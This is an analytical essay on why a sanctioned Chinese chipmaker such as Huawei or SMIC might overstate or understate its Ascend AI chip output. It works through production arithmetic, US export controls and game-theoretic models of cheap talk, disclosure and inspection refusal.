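# Incentives for a sanctioned chip producer to overstate or understate its output

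## What a chip producer would declare, and who reads the figure

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computers, designs the Ascend series, China's leading line of chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI). Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Ascend chips for Huawei. The United States restricts what both companies may buy. Nobody outside China knows how many Ascend chips they produce, and outside estimates disagree widely. Output is hard to estimate partly because a company under sanctions can gain by overstating or understating it. A high figure may attract customers and subsidies, deter rivals or make the sanctions look futile, but it may also bring tighter sanctions and expose the company's suppliers.

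In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement of capacity or output that a producer or its government makes to another state or an inspecting body. No AI agreement in force requires one for chips, although several proposals would. The current Chinese figures come from press statements, company roadmaps, stock-exchange filings and outsiders' estimates. Capacity means what a plant could make in a given period, and output means what it did make. Much of the potential misunderstanding comes from confusing the two, and more comes from confusing the units.

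### From wafer to chip

Chipmakers start with a wafer, a disc of silicon that measures 300 millimetres across at advanced plants. The plant prints the same circuit on it many times and saws it into rectangular pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. A packaging plant then mounts one or more good dies next to the memory, usually on a thin base of silicon wiring, to make the packaged chip that a customer buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, points out that people use the word "chip" for both the single die and the finished device. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, so counting dies gives twice the figure that counting finished devices does.

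A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimetres, enough for 106 such dies if nothing went to waste. Rectangles do not fill a circle, however. The usual correction for the rim (the wafer's circumference divided by the square root of twice the die's area) takes away about 26 and leaves about 80. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plant gives 5,000 wafers a month to the 910C and that 30% of the dies work:

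5,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies × 30% ÷ 2 dies per chip = 720,000 chips a year

At a yield of 60%, the same plant makes enough dies for 1.44 million chips. An official who knew only the exact wafer count could be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of two.

The number of chips also depends on die size. Defects fall more or less evenly over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield falls exponentially with die area and equals e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A 30% yield on a die of 665 square millimetres implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of roughly 400 square millimetres each, a change that Epoch AI attributes to yield. About 143 of these smaller dies would fit on a wafer, and at the same defect density about 48% would work, so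 the same 5,000 wafers a month would give nearly 2.1 million chips a year. The plant would make almost three times as many chips from the same amount of silicon, but according to Huawei's own roadmap each 950 has less processing power than a 910C.

All of these totals assume that memory is available for every die. The 910C needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that 1.6 million 910Cs would need 13 million stacks, or about eight each. They expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce around 2 million stacks in 2026. With only those stacks, the plant in the example would finish about 250,000 chips a year whether its yield was 30% or 60%, and the rest of its good dies would go unused. Memory also limits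 their forecast for all 910C production in 2026, which is 300,000 chips with the memory they expected and over 5 million with enough memory for every die. Huawei has since found a partial way round the shortage, as one version of the 950 appears to use slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity.

Capacity is just as open to interpretation. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, with only a small share going to Ascend because phone processors, which are smaller and yield better, made more business sense. Such a company could defend declaring its Ascend capacity as either the 5,000 wafers a month it now assigns to the chip or the 60,000 it could assign if Beijing ordered it to. At 30% yield, the first gives 720,000 chips a year and the second 8.64 million.

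SMIC publishes a capacity figure for its shareholders every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 1.1168 million wafers a month, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results. Utilisation, the number of wafers produced divided by the estimated capacity for the quarter, was 97.3%. Capacity is measured in 8-inch equivalents, which convert wafers by area, so one 300-millimetre wafer counts as 2.25 200-millimetre wafers. The example's 5,000 wafers would count as 11,250, about 1% of the total, so SMIC could halve or double its Ascend work with little effect on the published figure.

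Finished chips can come from wafers made outside China. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in breach of American export controls, and relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025. An accurate count of Ascend chips sold in those years therefore overstates SMIC's output.

Even an accurate count of finished chips doesn't show how much computing they can do. Analysts often convert the count to H100-equivalents, which measure computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips against 5.9 million from Nvidia, about a quarter as many. In H100-equivalents, the same estimate is 880,000 against 23 million, less than 4%. Someone who wanted Huawei to look strong would quote the chip count. The conversion is also generous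 to Huawei, because it uses performance on paper, and Epoch AI judges that Huawei's less mature software gets less out of the hardware.

### The American controls in late 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence. In 2020 the administration extended the licence requirement to any firm that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. It also added SMIC to the list that year, though the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that the government kept licensing tool sales to SMIC. Rules from 2022 onwards restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and rules of December 2024 added HBM. In May 2025 the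 Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of the controls, and warned that using them would also be a violation. Washington has since loosened some controls and tightened others. It now allows sales of Nvidia's H200, a relative of the H100 with faster memory, case by case, but still bans sales of the most advanced chips. A rule that would extend the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies is on hold until 10 January 2027, under the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that on 16 November 2026 the bureau restricted remote access to American chips through data centres in third countries.

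The largest gap concerns lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on wafers. China cannot buy the most advanced kind, but older deep-ultraviolet machines can still make advanced chips if the plant prints each layer in several passes. The House committee found that the bans on advanced deep-ultraviolet models covered only particular Chinese companies. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of such equipment by the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their rules. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, after negotiators had softened an outright ban on servicing into a requirement for American permission. The MATCH Act is not yet law, and Xinhua's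 *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France and three other countries had backed Dutch opposition to it.

### The audiences

A public figure for Ascend output reaches all its readers at once, and they use it for different decisions.

Officials and legislators in Washington decide which controls to keep, and the producer would like them to think that controls have failed and more would too. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported SMIC's record quarter alongside industry observers' view that China's switch to domestic chips was irreversible whether the United States tightened or relaxed its controls. The producer would prefer that Washington not learn which machine, part or supplier its output depends on.

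Beijing's funders decide where subsidies go. Patel and colleagues report that one state fund alone put $2 billion into CXMT. A company seeking such money wants its funders to believe that past grants produced chips and that further grants would produce more. It also has some reason not to claim too much, because a plant that reports complete success has a weaker case for help, and this year's figure may become the minimum for next year's target.

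Customers want to know whether chips will arrive. They are choosing among Ascend, other Chinese chips and whatever Nvidia may sell them, and a big production figure reassures a buyer who is about to rewrite software for Huawei's hardware. They can also catch an exaggeration sooner than anyone else, by counting deliveries. This may explain why Huawei announced both good and bad news at its September 2026 conference. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up. Admitting scarcity does Huawei little harm with buyers, who may take it as a sign of demand and order early.

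Military rivals read the same figure as a measure of what China could do if foreign supplies stopped. The Chinese side would like to appear able to manage without imports, so that nobody counts on a chip blockade to settle a crisis. But a figure that is too high might persuade a rival to build faster.

Future treaty partners are a hypothetical audience, but a producer that expects an agreement has reason to consider them now. A high declared baseline would benefit the producer if the agreement set quotas in proportion to existing capacity, but a low one would be better if the agreement required cuts or limited inspections to plants above a certain size.

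Huawei's interests overlap with the Chinese government's but are not identical. Huawei's Ascend chips compete with every Nvidia processor that enters China, while the government also cares about the total computing power available to Chinese AI developers, whatever its source. If a boast about Ascend output persuaded Washington to allow more Nvidia sales, those developers would gain and Huawei might lose orders. SMIC's interests differ from both, since it makes many products besides Ascend dies and relies on foreign toolmakers. Even a little publicity can attract attention, as it did for SMIC's smaller rival Hua Hong. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, noted that Hua Hong was reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's AI chip work for Huawei, when the Commerce Department was already restricting American supplies to some of Hua Hong's facilities.

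### Tightening and loosening

A high output figure can help or hurt a producer in Washington, depending on how the sanctioner (the state that imposes the restrictions) reacts. In a tightening response, the sanctioner takes high output as proof of a growing threat and adds controls, so a producer that expects this has reason to understate its output. In a loosening response, the sanctioner takes high output as proof that the controls are futile and relaxes them so that its own companies can at least have the sales. A producer that expects this response has reason to overstate.

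Within a year, perceived Chinese progress in chipmaking has prompted both calls for tighter export controls and a loosening of them. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) forecast that China's deep-ultraviolet machines would almost certainly be capable of printing millions of high-end dies in 2026 for Huawei to package, and argued on that basis for stricter controls on tools. In April, two House committee chairmen pressed for similar curbs as China appeared to be making breakthroughs, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). Yet in December 2025 the Trump administration had approved H200 sales to China. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes that decision partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor to Nvidia.

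The two responses concerned different goods. Belief in Huawei's strength helped to loosen the controls on finished chips and is now helping to tighten those on the machines that make them. This is close to the worst combination for Huawei, which faces more competition at home while its manufacturer has access to fewer tools. The size of the figure may also matter. In *Lithography War*, the commentator @lithos_graphein (2026) describes a working assumption in Washington that the United States must close the lithography gap before China's own machines make the controls irrelevant. If that is right, a figure that shows China catching up encourages tighter controls, while one that showed China was already independent would suggest that tightening them could achieve little.

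A low figure does not guarantee relief from controls either. McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce no more than about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, and concluded that the controls were working and should stay. Patel and colleagues went further and used the memory shortage to list places where Washington should press harder, with CXMT first. China's requests in trade talks that year had helped them identify memory as the weak point. Its negotiators had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

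## Models of one statement heard by two audiences

Economists call company roadmaps and press statements cheap talk because they cost almost nothing to make and outsiders can rarely check them. A sanctioned chipmaker has so much to gain by misleading people that readers might as well ignore such statements. But it cannot publish one figure for Beijing and another for Washington. If Beijing rewards a high figure and Washington punishes it, the two incentives might offset each other, so that the company does best by telling the truth. Economists have worked out the conditions for this, which are stricter than they first appear.

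### A single listener

Suppose a chipmaker's only audience is its funders, and it always wants them to think its output is higher. If one published figure led the funders to a higher estimate than another, every chipmaker would publish that figure, whatever its output. The funders would realise that the figure was uninformative and go back to their earlier estimate. Smith gives a short proof in *Cheap Talk*, a Stanford lecture on financial disclosure. Game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. In the model of conflict in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), costless private messages convey nothing even over several rounds.

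Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a milder conflict, in which the speaker wants the listener to be wrong by only a limited amount. They showed that the speaker can then credibly say which of several ranges the truth lies in, but nothing more exact. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them. The theorem stands.)

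For example, suppose output could be anything from zero to 1 million chips a year, with every value equally likely, and the producer wants its funders to believe it makes 100,000 more chips than it does. It can credibly tell them only whether output is below or above 300,000. Funders who hear "below" will estimate 150,000, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" will estimate 650,000. A producer that makes exactly 300,000 would like them to believe 400,000, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it has no preference between the two statements. Any smaller producer prefers the low estimate and any larger one prefers the high estimate, so both tell the truth. The upper range is much wider because the funders have to allow for exaggeration. If the producer wanted to exaggerate by 250,000 chips or more, it could tell them nothing credible.

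### Adding a second listener

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds a second listener and simplifies everything else. In its model, only the speaker observes which of two states the world is in. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the true state. In the chip case, state 1 is low output and state 2 is high output. Beijing decides whether to provide more money, and would rather give it to a producer with high output. Washington decides whether to tighten its controls, and would do so only if output is high.

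The producer's payoff has one part from Beijing and one from Washington. When output is low, v1 is how much more the producer gets from Beijing if Beijing believes output is low rather than high. When output is high, v2 is how much more it gets from Beijing if Beijing believes output is high rather than low. The corresponding gains from Washington are w1 and w2. A negative value means the producer would rather deceive that audience at that level of output.

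If the producer speaks to Beijing in private, Beijing can believe it only if neither v1 nor v2 is negative. Otherwise, the producer would lie in one of the states and its statement would be worthless in both. The same goes for Washington with w1 and w2. In public, the producer has to give both audiences the same figure, so only the totals matter, and the figure is credible if

v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0

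Suppose that v1 = −2 and v2 = 4, so the producer always wants Beijing to think its output is high, and that w1 = 3 and w2 = −3, so it always wants Washington to think its output is low. Neither audience could believe a private statement. But v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 both equal 1, so the producer does best by telling the truth in public, whether its output is low or high. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

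Now suppose Washington threatens harsher sanctions and w2 falls to −6. The total for a high producer is then −2, so it will claim to be low. Low producers still say they are low, so both kinds of producer now report a low figure and neither audience learns anything from it.

Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. The numbers below are invented to show one example of each.

| Case | Beijing (v1, v2) | Washington (w1, w2) | Totals | Who can believe a private figure? | Is a public figure credible? |
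|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 4 | 3, 1 | 6, 5 | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 4 | 3, −3 | 6, 1 | Beijing | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | −2, 4 | 3, −3 | 1, 1 | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | 3, 4 | 3, −6 | 6, −2 | Beijing | No |
| No communication | −2, 4 | 3, −6 | 1, −2 | Neither | No |

In three of the rows v1 is 3, so a low producer wants Beijing to know the truth, perhaps because planners would otherwise assign it orders that it could not fill. It can therefore be frank with Beijing in private, but whether it can also be frank in public depends on how much it fears Washington. If the fear is moderate, its incentive to be truthful with Beijing also keeps it truthful in public (one-sided discipline). If the fear is strong, it cannot credibly say in public what Beijing would have believed in private (subversion). Farrell and Gibbons suggest that summit meetings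 have the same problem, and that leaders who had to negotiate entirely in public might only posture.

"Cheap Talk with Two Audiences" also shows that a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private will be honest with both in public, because the speaker's gains from honesty with each audience are positive and so is their sum. The reverse does not hold, since under mutual discipline a speaker who would lie to either audience in private is honest when addressing both together. Contract theorists had found a similar effect, called countervailing incentives, in agents with reasons both to overstate and to understate.

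A producer that could make a credible public statement may still prefer to say nothing. In the mutual discipline example, if Beijing would provide the money and Washington would leave its controls alone without new information, a silent low producer gets 3, because Washington treats it correctly and Beijing funds it by mistake. A silent high producer gets 4. Either would get only 1 by publishing its true output. If Beijing would instead withhold the money and Washington would tighten its controls, silence gives a low producer −2 and a high producer −3, so both would rather publish. A chipmaker's silence about its output is therefore weak evidence that the output is low, since the company may just like what each audience already believes.

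### Why opposing rewards do not cancel by themselves

The model does not support the conclusion that Chinese output figures are trustworthy because Beijing and Washington reward opposite beliefs. Suppose that, whatever its real output, the producer gains b if Beijing believes its output is high and c if Washington believes its output is low. Then v1 = −b, v2 = b, w1 = c and w2 = −c. A low-output producer is honest if c ≥ b and a high-output producer is honest if b ≥ c, so both are honest only if b = c.

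If c is slightly larger than b, every producer claims low output, and if b is slightly larger, every producer claims high output. Even when the two are equal, the producer has no reason to prefer honesty, because every statement leaves it equally well off. Outsiders could never be sure that b and c were equal, and a new subsidy or sanction would make them unequal.

For the producer to report honestly, Washington's reward must be worth at least as much to it as Beijing's when its output is low, and Beijing's must be worth at least as much as Washington's when its output is high. If the value of each reward were the same at both output levels, these conditions would hold only when the two rewards happened to be equal. In the mutual discipline example, Beijing's reward was worth 2 to a low producer and 4 to a high one, while Washington's was worth 3 to both. The producer would have reported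 honestly with Washington's reward at any value from 2 to 4.

Real stakes might follow this pattern. Money and orders are worth more to a plant with a high yield because it gets more chips from each extra wafer. A low producer may also have more to fear from Washington if it has not yet bought the foreign machines it needs to expand.

The opposite pattern is also plausible. A struggling plant may need a subsidy most, and a successful one has more foreign machines that a ban on servicing could stop. Suppose Beijing's reward for looking high is worth 4 to a low producer and 2 to a high one, while Washington's reward for looking low is worth 2 and 4. Then the low producer wants to look high and the high producer wants to look low. Readers could not correct for this by treating high reports as low and low reports as high, because producers would then switch their reports. Which pattern fits Huawei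 or SMIC depends on their finances and stocks of equipment, which may change from year to year.

### Partly credible figures

The b = c result rules out complete honesty, but statements may still convey some information. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) studied a speaker whose rewards do not depend on the truth. They showed that every statement such a speaker makes in equilibrium must bring it the same reward, and that the speaker can gain credibility by making its most self-serving statement less informative.

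Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, noted that something similar can happen in Farrell and Gibbons' "no communication" case. Suppose Beijing's reward is worth 4 and Washington's is worth 6, and that high and low output are equally likely. Beijing pays if it thinks the chance of high output is at least 60%, and Washington tightens if it thinks the chance is more than 75%. At exactly 75%, Washington might or might not tighten.

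Suppose every high producer and a third of low producers claim high output. Beijing gives each of these claimants money worth 4. Washington tightens sanctions against two in three of them, for an average loss of 4 across all claimants. Producers that admit to low output get neither the money nor the sanctions. Either statement is therefore worth zero on average, and nobody has a reason to change. Readers still learn something, because a low figure is certainly true and a high figure raises the probability of high output from 50% to 75%.

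This pattern is fragile because it needs Washington to tighten at just the right rate. *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) examines how equilibria of this sort, with one listener, respond to small changes in the speaker's preferences. Only babbling survives every such change. At least one of the equilibria that are best for the speaker survives a range of small changes, but not all of them. This gives some support for predicting partial credibility, but not enough for an outside analyst to assume that a particular high figure is 75% reliable.

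Opposing temptations offset each other more easily if the producer wants to mislead each audience only up to a point. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two listeners, with the truth taking any value in a range. They found that a public speaker behaves as if it faced one listener whose bias is the average of the two. Suppose the producer wants Beijing to overestimate its output by 500,000 chips and Washington to underestimate it by 500,000. Neither would learn anything from a private message, because each bias exceeds the limit of 250,000. In public, the biases average to zero, so the producer can credibly publish its exact output.

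If the producer wants Washington to underestimate by only 300,000, its aims for the two audiences average to an exaggeration of 100,000. Its situation is then the same as in the earlier example with one listener, and it can credibly tell the public only whether its output is above or below 300,000. So when the two aims do not fully offset each other, the figures are coarser but still informative.

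This result is weaker when applied to chips because it depends on the assumption that too much deception can hurt the producer. In the model, a producer that wants Beijing to overestimate its output by 500,000 is worse off if Beijing overestimates it by 800,000. That may be true of a company that has to deliver what it promises. It is less likely to be true with Washington, where the company wants to look weak and a lower estimate may always be better. If more deception is always better with both audiences, and the stakes don't depend on the true output, the producer again needs b = c.

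### If Washington loosens instead

The model has so far assumed that Washington tightens controls when output is high. If Washington instead loosens them because they look futile, w1 and w2 change sign. With a stake of the same size, w1 is −3 and w2 is 3. Both audiences now reward exaggeration. A low producer's total is −5, so it claims high output, as a high producer does.

A small chance of loosening is enough to make a low producer exaggerate. Suppose the producer expects Washington to loosen with probability p and to tighten otherwise. The expected value of w1 is then 3 − 6p, and a low producer's total in the mutual discipline example is 1 − 6p. This total is negative if p is more than one in six, so the low producer will exaggerate. Recent American policy has gone both ways, so a Chinese producer could easily put the chance of loosening above one in six.

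The effect also depends on who is speaking. If looking strong leads to looser controls that let in more Nvidia chips, Huawei is worse off, which discourages it from exaggerating much as tighter controls would. The Chinese government may see the same loosening as a reward. A boast about Ascend output may therefore be less credible from an official than from Huawei.

### Where the stakes might come from

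Farrell and Gibbons take the stakes as given. Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, derives them from the problem of a firm that knows how strong demand is for its product and has to raise a fixed sum by selling shares. The firm wants investors to think demand is strong, so that they will accept a smaller share of the company, but it wants its competitor to think demand is weak, so that the competitor will produce less. Both audiences might believe a public statement about demand, though neither would believe a private one.

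In Smith's model, the price is t minus the two firms' total output, where t measures demand. The competitor produces a third of what it believes t to be, and the firm's profit is (t − the competitor's output)²/4. Investors take a share of the firm equal to K divided by the profit they expect.

Suppose, for illustration, that t is either 9 or 12.

If demand is weak (t = 9) and the firm says so, the competitor makes 3 units, the profit is 9, and the original owners keep 9 − K. If the firm claims that demand is strong, the competitor makes 4 units and the profit falls to 6.25, but investors who expect a profit of 16 take a share of only K/16. The owners then keep 6.25 × (1 − K/16). They keep more by being honest if K is at most about 4.5.

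If demand is strong (t = 12) and the firm says so, the owners keep 16 − K. If the firm claims that demand is weak, the competitor makes 3 units and the firm's profit rises to 20.25, but investors take a share of K/9, so the owners keep 20.25 × (1 − K/9). The owners keep more by telling the truth if K is above 3.4.

The firm's public statement is therefore credible if the firm needs to raise between 3.4 and about 4.5. If it needs less, it worries mainly about its competitor and always says that demand is weak, and if it needs more, it worries mainly about investors and always says that demand is strong. Gigler allowed demand to take any value in a range, and the firm can then credibly announce only a band in which demand falls. Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, a set of slides on the paper, notes that in the simplest case, with two bands, statements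 by firms with strong demand become more precise as K rises, while those by firms with weak demand become less precise.

In Gigler's model, a sanctioned chipmaker's investors would be Beijing's funds and other investors, and its competitor would be Washington. In this reading of the model, a chipmaker with plenty of money would tend to understate its output, and one that badly needed money would tend to overstate it. The same company could do both within a few years as its finances changed, so the bias in its old figures would be a poor guide to the bias in its new ones.

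The comparison is limited because the competitor in Gigler's model responds to news of strong demand by making a little more, while the US government can cut a plant off from its tools. Perhaps no realistic subsidy would be large enough to offset that loss.

Company accounts are also not quite cheap talk. Smith warns that cheap-talk models have limited use for firms' public disclosures, because a misleading statement can lead to a lawsuit. SMIC's quarterly capacity figure may therefore be more reliable than a remark at a conference, but it covers so many products that readers can infer little about Ascend from it.

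### Public and private declarations

A government that had to declare its chip output under an agreement might well ask for confidentiality to protect trade secrets. In these models, confidentiality removes an audience, and whether that helps depends on which audience remains.

In the mutual discipline example, a producer that reported only to Washington would always report low output, because admitting to more would gain it nothing from Beijing. Publishing the figure would offset this incentive to understate, because Beijing would see it too. In the subversion example, the producer would tell Beijing the truth in private but not in public. A confidential declaration therefore makes sense only if the body that receives it gives the producer no reason to lie. An agency that passed the data to American export-control officials would give it such a reason.

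Publishing an output figure creates mutual discipline only if a high producer would lose support at home by publishing a low one. If Beijing's funders can visit the plant and read its books, they will ignore the public figure, and v1 and v2 are in effect zero. Only the stakes in Washington are left, so a high producer will claim to be low. The Chinese state finances much of the industry and can demand records, so it probably knows far more than any published figure would reveal. Customers and private investors know less, so they may do more than the state to deter a false figure.

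A similar difficulty appears when the producer can prove what it says. Economists treat this as a separate class of model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that a speaker in these models can withhold information but cannot lie. Koessler's *Lobbying with two audiences* (2008) reworks Farrell and Gibbons' problem with such statements. Mutual discipline disappears, and it becomes possible that the speaker would reveal everything to each listener in private but not to both in public. Proof from an inspector could therefore reverse the argument for publication, because a producer may be more willing to share proof in private, whereas figures that no one can check may be more credible in public.

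Farrell and Gibbons' result that mutual subversion cannot occur also depends on their model having only two states. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) added a third state and found that a speaker may be able to tell each listener a different part of the truth in private, but nothing in public. For example, a chipmaker might be able to credibly tell Beijing when its output was very low and Washington when it was very high, but be unable to make either claim credibly in public.

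McLean also added a third audience and found cases in which the speaker is honest only when all three are present. This matters for chips because a producer's public figure has more than two audiences. In the "no communication" example, the totals were 1 for a low producer and −2 for a high one. Suppose customers also hear the figure, and their belief in high output is worth 1 to a low producer, which can fill few orders, and 3 to a high producer, which can fill many. The totals become 0 and 1, and the public figure is credible again.

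Public messages look even better when the listeners make one decision together. *Going Public* (2026), a model of collective decisions, proves that public messages can achieve every outcome that private ones can, so the speaker gains nothing from telling each listener something different. Speaking publicly can also add credibility. The model might fit a treaty commission whose members vote on how to respond to a declaration, but it does not fit Beijing and Washington, which decide separately and want different things.

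A speaker can do better by combining public and private statements than by using either alone. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, the speaker shares one listener's interests completely and wants to mislead the other. Suppose that a producer wants an inspectorate to know its true output and wants Washington to underestimate it by 250,000 chips, on the same scale of zero to 1 million. It announces publicly whether its output is above or below about 732,000 and, if it is above, tells the inspectorate the exact figure privately. The producer's average loss is then 0.129, compared with 0.135 for public statements alone and 0.146 for private ones alone. The gain is small, and it requires that the producer have no wish to deceive the inspectorate. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), Battaglini and Makarov tested a simpler game with several listeners in the laboratory.

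These results don't carry over directly to a declaration that has consequences of its own. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company choosing between two legal ways to value its stock during inflation. One method gives higher reported profits, which please investors but also raise the company's tax bill. They point out that this is not cheap talk, because the tax depends on the reported profit and not on what the tax authority believes. Similarly, if a treaty set each country's chip quota as a percentage of its declared capacity, the producer would gain from a high declaration even if nobody believed it.

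## Models of hiding capability and refusing inspection

In cheap-talk models, nobody can check the producer's claims. But a chipmaker could let inspectors count its wafers, and one with nothing to hide would seem to have every reason to do so. According to a well-known argument in economics, observers should therefore conclude that a producer that refuses is hiding something. Later work on weapons and war found several reasons to refuse even when proof costs almost nothing and is never wrong, and most of them could apply to a company under sanctions.

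### The unravelling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) studied a seller that knows how good its product is and can prove it. He concluded that such a seller will disclose everything. The economist Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion in a similar analysis published that year.

For example, suppose a plant makes 200,000, 400,000, 600,000, 800,000 or 1 million chips a year, all equally likely, and its funders give more to plants with higher output. If no plant offered proof, the funders would estimate 600,000. Plants that make 800,000 or 1 million would then gain by letting inspectors in to prove it. The funders would lower their estimate for the remaining plants to 400,000, so the 600,000 plant would gain from offering proof too. That would lower the estimate to 300,000, and the 400,000 plant would do the same.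 Only the 200,000 plant would stay silent, so the funders could infer its output. Economists call this unravelling.

If the audience is Washington, and Washington tightens controls on high producers, the process reverses. The plant with the lowest output asks for inspectors first, and Washington eventually assumes that any plant that doesn't ask is producing 1 million.

The unravelling argument, that readers will take silence to mean the worst, holds only if proof is easy to provide and readers are sure that the plant knows its own output. If the plant might not have measured its yield, its silence doesn't show that it is hiding a bad result. Everyone must also agree on which answer is the worst. When Beijing rewards high output and Washington punishes it, no answer is the worst for both, so silence has no obvious meaning.

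### Proof that invites an attack

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, found another way for unravelling to fail. In their model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that starts without any. The game runs as follows:

1. The big power privately learns how much it would gain by attacking. The small power privately learns whether it is "normal" or "crazy", where a crazy one might, for example, share weapons with terrorists.
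2. The big power sends a message, which costs nothing.
3. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail.
4. The small power learns whether the programme worked, then admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes.
5. The big power decides whether to attack.

This table lists the big power's payoff first. The small power's programme also reduces its payoff, and any inspection reduces it by a small amount.

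| | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | a − c, g − L | a, −L |
| Big power does not attack | −d, v | 0, 0 |

The big power's gain from attacking is *a*, and *c* is its extra loss if the opponent is armed. *L* is what the small power loses in an attack, and *g* is the part of that loss its weapons prevent. *d* is the big power's loss from leaving an armed small power alone, which is much higher if the small power is crazy. *v* is the small power's peacetime benefit from its weapons, which is zero if it is normal and positive if it is crazy.

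Big powers come in three kinds. Doves have a negative value of *a* and would not attack an unarmed country. Hawks attack whether or not the country is armed. Opportunists attack only if they think it is probably unarmed.

This example uses invented numbers. The value of a is equally likely to fall anywhere from −4 to 4, with c = 4, L = 5 and g = 4. One small power in ten is crazy, and d is 5 for a crazy one and 1 for a normal one. The programme costs 0.8 and works half the time. Under these assumptions, half of big powers are doves, 32.5% are opportunists and 17.5% are hawks.

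In a full-disclosure equilibrium, the small power admits inspectors if it is armed, and everyone takes a refusal to mean that it is unarmed. Hawks and opportunists both attack unarmed countries, so an unarmed country faces a 50% chance of attack, compared with 17.5% for an armed one. Every small power therefore pays for a weapons programme, and half of them end up armed.

In the full-ambiguity equilibrium, no small power admits inspectors. An opportunistic big power with little to gain from attacking holds back because the small power might be armed. A normal small power therefore has less need of weapons and pays for a weapons programme only 63% of the time. Overall, a third of small powers are armed, and the big power attacks 40% of the time.

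An unarmed country refuses inspection here because proof that it had no weapons would raise the chance of attack from 40% to 50%. An armed country also refuses, because the big power may take a display of weapons as a sign of craziness. A crazy country gets more out of its weapons in peacetime, so it has more to gain by displaying them if this prevents an attack. The big power would rather attack a crazy country with weapons than an unarmed one, and in the example, a country that displayed its weapons would face a 62.5% chance of attack. If d for a crazy country were below c, weapons would deter an attack whoever held them, and full disclosure would be the only remaining outcome.

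In the third equilibrium, the big power's message affects what the small power does. Opportunists in the middle of their range want to know whether an attack is safe, so they send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspection. The small power then always pays for a programme, and admits inspectors if the programme works. Doves and hawks have already decided what to do, so they send a conciliatory message to discourage arming. With the numbers above, about 9% of big powers send the tough message, and a normal small power that hears the conciliatory one arms 58% of the time. If hawks are too common relative to doves, the conciliatory message does not reassure the small power and this equilibrium no longer exists.

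Inspection leads to more weapons in this model because the big power can't make a binding promise to leave an unarmed small power alone. If it could, the small power would admit inspectors and save the cost of a weapons programme. But an opportunistic big power would break its promise as soon as the inspectors reported. The closest it can come to a binding promise is not to ask for inspection. The small power then relies on "deterrence by doubt", a phrase that Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, trace to an Iraqi general's description of Saddam Hussein's policy.

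Baliga and Sjöström point out that countries with weapons may also keep quiet about them to avoid sanctions. They cite a North Korean vice-minister who told visiting American scientists that confirming his country's weapons might lead the United States to act against it.

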